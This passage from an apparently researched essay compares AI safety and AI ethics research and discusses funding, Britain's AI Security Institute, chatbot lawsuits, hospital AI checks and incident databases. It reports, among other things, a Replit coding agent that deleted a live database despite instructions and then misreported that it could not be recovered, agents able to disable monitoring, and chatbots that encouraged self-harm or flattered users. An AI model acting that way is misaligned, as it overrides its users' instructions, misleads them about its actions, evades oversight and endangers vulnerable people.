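The most recent count, published by Silva in November 2026, used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout and numbered 1,213 in 2025, the first year safety papers outnumbered them. Over the whole period, there were still almost twice as many ethics papers (4,226) as safety papers (2,182).

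Most of the safety papers were not directly about catastrophe, even under a definition that favours it. Interpretability accounted for 761 of them. Another 422 were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 398 were about alignment training. The subjects closest to the public warnings were almost absent:

- scheming and deception: 14 papers
- tests for dangerous capabilities: 11 papers
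- methods for controlling a model that may be working against its developers: 2 papers
- biological risk: 1 paper

These 28 papers make up 1.3 per cent of the safety research. This probably understates interest in catastrophe, because Silva counted each paper under one main subject. A paper about extracting weapon instructions from a model counts as red-teaming, and many people study interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive model. The labels are also imperfect. A second language model gave the same answer as the first in 85 per cent of cases on whether safety or ethics was a central aim of a paper, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Still, the labelling errors would have to be enormous for most of the safety research to be about catastrophe.

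The growth in safety research also followed the spread of chatbots. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work, and by 2025 about 60 per cent were about attacking language models, defending them or restricting what they do. Such work may help against a future catastrophe, but it also helps companies stop their current chatbots from insulting customers.

Research on people affected by AI did not grow in the same way. Silva found that 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities, whose treatment was Silva's main concern. Some researchers have found that toxicity filters, which are meant to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English, but they framed those findings as ethics, so the findings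 did not enter the safety literature.

The ethics papers have a similar but milder weakness. Only 4.8 per cent drew on systems in use and 4.9 per cent involved an audit, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 per cent of safety papers. Ethics researchers study people much more often than safety researchers do, but most also rely on automated measurements, and few observe a product in use in a hospital or a hiring department. Moving every safety researcher into ethics would therefore not by itself produce much evidence about deployed systems.

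Two other studies from 2026 fit this pattern. *Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 safety papers among the roughly 18,000 presented at leading technical conferences in 2025, or about 12 per cent. Its definition of safety is evidently broader than Silva's, but only 10 of the 18,000 papers dealt with threats to thinking and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of safety and ethics papers. Only the safety papers had terms for catastrophic risk, but they also had their own terms for software faults and for attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a model. Catastrophe is therefore one of the subjects that distinguish safety papers from ethics papers, but most safety papers are not about it.

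### Reviews, risk catalogues and plans for frontier models

An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, reached a similar result by a different method. Kasirzadeh also proposed the accumulative hypothesis. The two searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened nearly 2,800 results, read the most promising in full, kept 383 and sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that causes a model to make mistakes. Next was a lack of monitoring, which included research on models whose workings nobody can inspect. The least common was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, such as an agent tampering with its own reward. This group included the papers directly about existential risk.

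Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering of reliable technology, and that people are wrong to equate it with existential risk. Their search made that result more likely because it looked for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is the usual word for a model that works well on noisy data. They also left out most preprints and research published by companies, where much of the work on advanced AI appears. The review ended just before the surge in safety papers that Silva measured, which began in earnest in 2024.

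Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is not a good measure of work on deployed systems either. They excluded papers whose lessons applied only to one field, so a study of one hospital's diagnostic tool would not have qualified. A method for handling noisy data may make such a tool safer, but a paper about the method doesn't show whether the hospital uses it.

Catalogues of AI risks are broader. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at MIT, collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. Of these documents, 69 include at least one risk that arises after deployment, and 46 include at least one that arises before it. Of the risks the team could classify, 62 per cent arise after deployment and 13 per cent before, and the rest span both periods or have no clear timing.

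This does not prove that the catalogues favour present harms. Slattery and colleagues call a risk post-deployment if it occurs once a model has been trained and released, which covers both a biased loan decision today and a takeover by a released model in 2040. Whether a risk is classed as pre-deployment or post-deployment therefore doesn't show whether it is catastrophic, and the 69 documents include Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic risks. A catalogue's writers can also add discrimination to their list in an afternoon, and the entry shows only that they thought of it. Even so, the average document covered just 8 of the 24 kinds of risk that Slattery and colleagues distinguish.

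The emphasis on catastrophe is clearest in writing about managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, especially in developers' own frontier safety frameworks. The wider literature on these models favours checks before release. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 recommended measures from 13 widely discussed documents, including government guidance, academic reports and a California bill. Testing and auditing made up 15 per cent of the measures, and monitoring after deployment made up 6 per cent. Only 2 per cent concerned users' rights, such as the right to an explanation or a remedy, and 8 of the 13 documents had no such measure. The documents also contained less about what AI buyers, users and affected communities could do.

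Saeri and colleagues chose the documents behind these percentages by judgement, and two long ones, from NIST and the British government, supplied 45 per cent of the measures. Testing can look for bias as well as for whether a system could help someone build weapons, and many of the documents do not say which risk a measure is for. The count is therefore better evidence that the documents favour acting before release than that they prioritise catastrophic risks.

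Much of the disagreement among these studies arises because they cover different kinds of writing. Frontier safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophe, while conference proceedings contain a great deal of technical work and comparatively little about extinction. Companies' research falls somewhere between the two, but nobody has measured how much of it concerns catastrophe. The counts also miss some of the most detailed work on catastrophic risk. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, and Silva excluded industry reports and workshops. METR's reviews of Anthropic and its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would not appear in any of the conference counts. The 28 papers are therefore a fair guide to what the main conferences publish on catastrophic risk, but a poor guide to all the effort going into it.

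### Why researchers study models more than their use

Some founders of the field of AI safety thought that preventing extinction mattered more than anything else, and their reasons still influence which problems researchers choose. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment research and model testing partly to this philosophy. In their view, the philosophy treats the model itself as the source of danger, so researchers examine the model and pay less attention to the product and the people around it.

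Funders can make such a preference last. A foundation that regards extinction as the most important problem will pay for research on it, and young researchers will learn the methods that win grants. Roytburg and Miller say that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, strongly influences AI safety, and they list separate funding streams among the reasons the camps stay apart. Silva likewise describes safety researchers as having overlapping funders. None of them measured the grants, so the size of this effect is unknown. Philanthropists also fund work on the other side. Strauss and colleagues had support from the Sloan and McGovern foundations and the Omidyar Network, and a programme at Schmidt Sciences paid for Kasirzadeh's part in the review that challenged the focus on existential risk.

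Commercial incentives may explain more of what companies publish. Alignment training makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer, so a company can justify its cost even if nobody there worries about catastrophe. Customers also notice when a chatbot invents facts. In Strauss and colleagues' table, accuracy is the only topic that makes up about twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities' papers. The other seven topics together make up about 5 per cent of universities' papers and 3 per cent of companies'. Companies would likely produce this pattern if they preferred to publish on faults whose repair helps sales, although a difference of two percentage points could have other causes.

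Published papers also cover only part of what companies study. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Developers revise their models in response to users' experience, so some have presumably studied harms that they never described publicly. This private work may help their customers, but other developers cannot learn from it and outsiders cannot check it.

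Liability gives companies another reason to stay silent. If a developer publishes evidence that its chatbot makes depressed users worse, bereaved families can use it in court. Nobody can sue over harm from a future model that might deceive its makers, so a paper on that subject doesn't carry the same risk. Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about their usage records an "economically rational response" to the risk of lawsuits and to competition. They cite examples, including the suits against Character.AI over teenagers' self-harm and nearly 30 copyright cases against developers by early 2025, but they did not test whether fear of litigation had stopped any particular study.

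The legal difference between the two kinds of research may now be shrinking. In its suit over the Hugging Face break-in, California relies partly on OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring. A company's lawyers could conclude that publishing research on loss of control is legally risky too. But liability can also encourage research, since a company that has studied a known harm and acted on the results can more easily show that it took care.

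Universities also do little research on the eight high-risk topics, which make up only 6 per cent of their papers on generative AI. Company incentives cannot explain this, because academics don't sell chatbots and are rarely sued over them. Part of the reason is that only companies hold the records of how people use their products. According to Strauss and colleagues, these include users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and internal measurements of how often a model fails. Outsiders have only the incidents that reach the press and a few collections of conversations, many of them old. The companies' own analysis also has gaps. Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations covered people who used its own app in early 2025, but not those who used the model through another business's product.

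Some questions are much easier to study than others. Anyone with an ordinary account can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in reply to a thousand invented messages. A researcher who wants to know whether such advice changed what people did has to follow real users for months, with their consent and usually with the company's help. Conferences publish far more studies of the first kind, and 94 per cent of Silva's safety papers used automated measurements. Several researchers have proposed ways to give outsiders access to companies' usage data.

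Better access would not remove every obstacle to studying deployed systems. Researchers can interview job applicants or observe nurses who work with an AI tool without a developer's logs, but such studies are slow, and the model may have changed before the results appear. An academic who needs publications can produce several benchmark papers in the same time. That pressure applies equally to researchers whether they fear extinction or discrimination, which may be why even the ethics papers rarely study deployed systems.

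## Whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harm

Counts of research papers show how much work each subject gets, but not whether one gained at the other's expense. Critics' claim that attention to catastrophe has come at the expense of present harms is often called the distraction argument. Talk of catastrophe might make the public worry less about present harms, reduce news coverage of them, draw away money and researchers, or take up legislators' time, and any of these could happen without the others.

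The argument also needs more steps than its supporters usually give it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from 2025, sets out these steps. A critic who says that companies use talk of extinction to keep public debate on the future has to show that companies do keep it there, that the talk of extinction causes this, and that present harms get less attention as a result. The paper casts doubt on the first step, since companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

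### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether headlines about catastrophe make people worry less about AI's present harms. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the article's opening lines. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every group.

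Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. The last column gives the P value, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected P |
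|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
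| Impact of present harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and most measures of concern about present harms stayed level or rose slightly. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every harm on the list. The third experiment's uncorrected figures make a large fall unlikely, but they are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. In every group of that experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

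Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The experiments can't settle what happens to budgets or laws, because participants could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, as a minister with one research budget must. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas officials and foundation boards may hear the same argument from their advisers for years. A few dozen such people can redirect a great deal of money even if public opinion doesn't change.

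*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that concern about catastrophe does not distract individuals from present harm, but leaves open how that concern affects institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

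### Messages that move people to act

Worrying about AI does not necessarily mean being ready to act, for example by signing a petition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act. The researchers wrote 18 messages on six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

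Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest. An attack with such weapons would also be a catastrophe, so the abstractness of extinction may have put people off more than the scale of the danger did. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the low score does not mean that messages about extinction had no effect. The test also did not require anyone to sign anything.

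Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors are at Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as members of the AI safety community, and warnings of extinction had moved them to act. Their result goes against the message that persuaded them, which is some reason to trust it, but it also supports the kind of campaign they recommend.

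The test makes one route to displacement less plausible, because a message that moves so few people is unlikely to crowd out their other worries, but it did not measure displacement itself. Search data also weigh against displacement. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, and barely responded to the Bletchley summit. In August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" also rose. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile, but in this case a present harm seems to have drawn attention to extinction risk.

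They hope to use this, because a campaign about children could lead to testing before release, independent audits and clearer liability, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit it could just as easily lead only to age limits on chatbots.

### News coverage

Existential risk takes up a small part of the news about AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks from AI. The articles came from 27 countries, appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, and could each fall into several categories. Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy in 32.9 per cent, and existential risk in 7.2 per cent.

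Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, the loss would have been about 7 per cent of this coverage. But in a count, a front-page story has the same weight as a brief item. The figures also combine almost three years, so they don't show whether reporting on discrimination fell after the warnings of 2023. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that the model had put about 15 per cent of the harms in a plainly wrong category.

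Some present harms do get little coverage. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers studied news coverage in six countries and found that the group of risks that includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use got the least, at 9.3 per cent of articles. The two most-covered groups were socioeconomic and environmental harm, and malicious use. Overreliance therefore seems to have lost coverage mainly to other harms that people already face, such as lost jobs and disinformation.

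### Legislators' time

Concern about catastrophe could displace concern about present harm in a legislature, which has limited days for hearings and votes, but the evidence from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although warnings of extinction had been in the news for months. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. Introducing a bill takes little time, though, and these examples don't show how legislators divided their hearings and votes between catastrophic risks and present harms.

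The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The UK government had explained beforehand that it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or automation, but thought existing international processes and national policies could handle them better. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes and policies do address these problems.

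Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", used to make the distraction argument but has publicly withdrawn it. He now thinks it was wrong about policy as well as about individuals, because the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts even while refusing to work together.

### Money and staff

Some groups working on present harms gained funding in 2023, when critics might have expected them to lose it. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's research institute, $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years, raising the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants take months to arrange, so these decisions may have been made too early to reflect any shift in attention toward catastrophe.

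Funding for work on catastrophic risk has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expects its giving to rise from $60 million to $350 million. These totals may overlap because funders also give through each other.

A wide gap in funding does not by itself show that AI safety has displaced work on present harm. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so a dollar it moves into AI safety might otherwise have gone to a clinic rather than an audit of hiring software. In 2026 it offered $10–30 million for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is only 1 to 3 per cent of what it expects to spend on AI safety.

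Whether present harms lose money depends on how fast the total grows. Suppose a fund has a budget B and spends a share s of it on catastrophe. The budget then grows by a factor g, and the share changes to s′. Spending on present harms falls only if

g × (1 − s′) < 1 − s.

When a fixed budget is divided between catastrophic risk and present harms, raising the share for catastrophic risk cuts the money for present harms. Suppose a £100 million fund raises the share it spends on catastrophic risk from 60 to 75 per cent. Spending on present harms falls from £40 million to £25 million. If the fund doubles at the same time, spending on present harms rises to £50 million, even though its share falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Critics who cite shares and defenders who cite totals can therefore both be right.

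Philanthropic funding seems to have been growing recently, but the supply of skilled people is harder to increase. Donors who want to reduce catastrophic risk now seem to need staff who can assess proposals more than they need money, and a researcher who joins a team working on loss of control is not available to study hiring tools that year. Concern about catastrophe is therefore more likely to draw staff away from work on present harm than to draw grants away from it, but there are no good figures on how many people have moved.

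### Britain's AI Safety Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped a present harm from its work. When the UK government set it up in November 2023, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four early priorities for testing: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects.

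On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 list. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned".

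Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the department was dealing with bias in other ways, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The letter gave no budget for either, so it doesn't establish whether they replaced what the institute had stopped doing.

Fear of catastrophe is a weak explanation for the change. The institute had kept both bias and loss of control on its list for 15 months, under two governments. Its new priorities also included fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are already harming people. Politics had changed more than forecasts of catastrophe had. Fortune (2025) likened Kyle's talk of unleashing AI for economic growth to other calls at the time to stop being risk-averse about AI.

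The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also taken up other present harms since then. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes "societal resilience" as a new activity for 2025, covering overreliance, unreliable outputs and disruption to the labour market. Another team studies manipulation, emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether AI advice on health or relationships leaves people better off. AISI staff write in *Navigating the uncharted* that chatbots have already influenced young people towards self-harm. In mid-2026, AISI's list of research areas still included both teams' subjects, but not discrimination or privacy.

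AISI's funding has grown too. It received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to growing worry about cyberattacks, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing.

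techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts at least £415 million for AI security in a package worth more than £700 million. Much of the security money is for defence against cyberattacks, which are already happening. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announces an additional £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and living standards. None of the measures techUK lists specifically addresses discrimination or privacy.

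## Which risks of deployed systems go unmanaged

Even with more funding, which Britain has promised, model testing would miss much of the harm from deployed systems, because some of it arises only when people use a product. Lawyers and journalists have documented many individual cases, but public records of AI incidents are too incomplete to show on their own whether these systems are becoming more dangerous.

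### Why some harms appear only in use

Testers typically send a model one question or a short exchange, but someone who confides in a chatbot may send thousands of messages. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that models differ in how much they degrade over long conversations, so a model that mentions a crisis line in its first reply may not do so in its five-hundredth. Active users of Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, spend an average of two hours a day talking to them, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Months of flattering answers could strengthen a delusion, even if a single one may do no harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained of flattery.

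Developers also test a different product from the one many people use. Other businesses build services on a model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Strauss and colleagues point out that many of the safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing when a business uses the model this way, and that the business is then responsible for adding them. There is little or no published research on how many businesses add safeguards or how well those safeguards work.

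The people who use a system may also differ from those in the test data. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* warns that a clinical model's performance depends heavily on its training data and may be worse for particular patients. Similarly, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that the health questions people really ask chatbots often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people change how they ask as they get used to a model. Most of the team work at Google, which sells such models, yet they conclude that monitoring based on complaints and serious incidents is unlikely to be enough.

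A wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it, and testing the model alone cannot show who will. In a December 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, double the share a year earlier. About 72 per cent of these users had used ChatGPT, but only 15 per cent had used a product from a healthcare provider. Many of them probably had no professional to check the answer before they relied on it.

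### Lawsuits over chatbots

On 14 October 2026, eight states separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and of misleading parents about its safety. Iowa's petition cites parents who say a combination of drugs killed their teenage son after ChatGPT told him he could take it safely. Because the states accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers, they may be able to win without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death.

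OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its parental controls, break reminders and protections for young users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The courts have yet to test the states' allegations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* recounts that in the earlier case over the suicide of Adam Raine, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so this rate would mean nearly 1.3 million people a week. The estimate came after Raine's death and doesn't show what OpenAI could have foreseen before then, but it would be much harder for the company to call such conversations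 unforeseeable now.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes as the first state action against an AI chatbot. An unredacted version of the complaint followed in October. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that the circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear, so investigators may have prompted some of them. However, one piece of evidence came from a user, who emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had become aggressive and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, Character.AI was warned directly ten months before the state sued.

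Lawsuits are a poor substitute for managing such risks in advance. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff. This created a new problem for the states, because the company held children's private conversations that a buyer might want. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Lawsuits against one company also do not necessarily restrain another. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta began to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after families had sued Character.AI over teenagers' self-harm.

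The attorneys general rely on old consumer laws partly because Congress has not acted. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, called it "foolish" to wait. Kobach said that members of Congress had submitted more than 150 bills and that most had not even had a committee vote. Arkansas's lawsuit goes beyond chatbots and also asks for limits on testing advanced AI and developing self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, so a case about harm to users could restrict research that people fear could be catastrophic.

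### Hospital software, face recognition and business agents

American hospitals check their software more than critics sometimes suggest, but unevenly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey of hospitals that use predictive AI, which is software that estimates, for example, which patients will deteriorate. The table shows the share of these hospitals that carried out each check in 2024.

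| Check | On at least some models | On all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% |

Few hospitals said they made no checks. Most of the remainder did not know, including 21 per cent when asked about bias. That is worrying, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. About half of hospitals responded, and the answers don't show how good the tests were, since a hospital could count a brief look at a vendor's figures as an evaluation.

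Healthcare Dive reported that only 44 per cent of hospitals using predictive models in the previous year's survey had tested them for bias locally. Chang and colleagues report that 44 per cent tested all or most of their models for bias that year, and another 29 per cent tested some or a few. Healthcare Dive's figure therefore seems to leave out hospitals that tested only some of their models.

Hospitals that develop their own models are more likely to test them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, probably because building and testing models require similar expertise. Chang and colleagues also found less testing at small and independent hospitals. These hospitals depend more on a vendor's assurance that a model will work for their patients.

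*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 per cent in 2024. Nearly three quarters used AI to write notes from recordings of consultations, and about a third had a chatbot for patients. The study did not measure whether hospitals test these tools, and the reassuring figures for predictive AI may not apply to generative AI. A hospital can compare a prediction with what happened to the patient, but checking a written summary means reading it against the original record.

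In policing, much of the danger comes from how officers treat a facial recognition match. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after the software suggested Williams as a possible match and the victim picked out the same photo. The *New York Times* reported that August, after prosecutors had dropped the case, that Williams was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Laboratory tests can measure how often the software suggests the wrong face, but not how often officers will trust the suggestion over a description.

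The American Civil Liberties Union, in a 2026 article that Mengesha and colleagues cite, counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. That count could mean that such errors are rare, or that few defendants learn that police used the software. Without knowing how many searches led to arrests, nobody can calculate an error rate.

AI agents create a more direct risk for businesses because they can act on their own mistakes. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, posted that a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent's messages then wrongly indicated that Lemkin could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones. This is a routine precaution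 in software engineering, and Replit could have taken it before any agent went wrong. The episode is public because Lemkin posted about it, and a company embarrassed by a similar loss might well keep quiet.

### What incident databases miss

Two public collections, both drawing mainly on news articles, try to bring such cases together. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", or events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, where human editors review them, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of the submissions. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories and groups articles over a four-day period, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may appear as a separate incident.

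Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an event must pass to reach an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of conspicuous events get through each stage, so that about 53 per cent reach the database (0.9⁶). If only half of less conspicuous events get through each stage, 1.6 per cent reach it (0.5⁶). Conspicuous events would then appear in the database 34 times as often as the others, even if both kinds were equally common.

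Officials who set priorities by the number of recorded incidents would tend to neglect harms to people with little access to journalists or lawyers. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can spread online within hours. But if a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes, the victims may never learn why they cannot borrow.

Even if the databases recorded every harm, the total could rise simply because more people used AI. Mengesha and colleagues therefore separate three quantities:

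recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention. Each possibility requires a different response, and the count alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### Chatbots and self-harm, adjusted for exposure

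Mengesha and colleagues applied this reasoning to conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a failure whenever a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or did not discourage them. The figures therefore measure bad responses, not injuries or deaths. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | About 4 million | About 12 million |
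| Conversations with a bad response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | About 33% |

The failure rate fell by almost half, but the number of bad responses rose by about two thirds because the number of risky conversations tripled. Someone who looked only at the quality of the product would see progress and miss the growing number of people at risk.

No company publishes these totals, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, assumed 18 per cent were American, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbots. This gave about 34 million American chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's 0.15 per cent gives about 51,000 risky conversations a week, rising to 365,000, over the same period. To estimate bad responses, they used OpenAI's evaluations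 of successive models, which implied failure rates of about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15 per cent that OpenAI reported in October 2025 holds for every month of both years.
- Each person at risk has one such conversation a week.
- Other chatbots attract the same proportion of people at risk as ChatGPT and fail as often.
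- Failure rates from conversations that OpenAI chose as "challenging" also apply to ordinary ones.

The third assumption is especially doubtful for companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users think. The fourth probably makes the estimated failure rate too high, since a model is likely to do better in easier conversations. OpenAI also published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the estimate for early 2024 is partly a guess.

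Mengesha and colleagues calculate the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of risky conversations by OpenAI's failure rates. Dividing bad responses by risky conversations therefore only gives an average of those rates, so the fall from 60 to 33 per cent is not independent evidence that chatbots became safer. If OpenAI's evaluations understated its newer models' failure rates, the real improvement would be smaller or might disappear.

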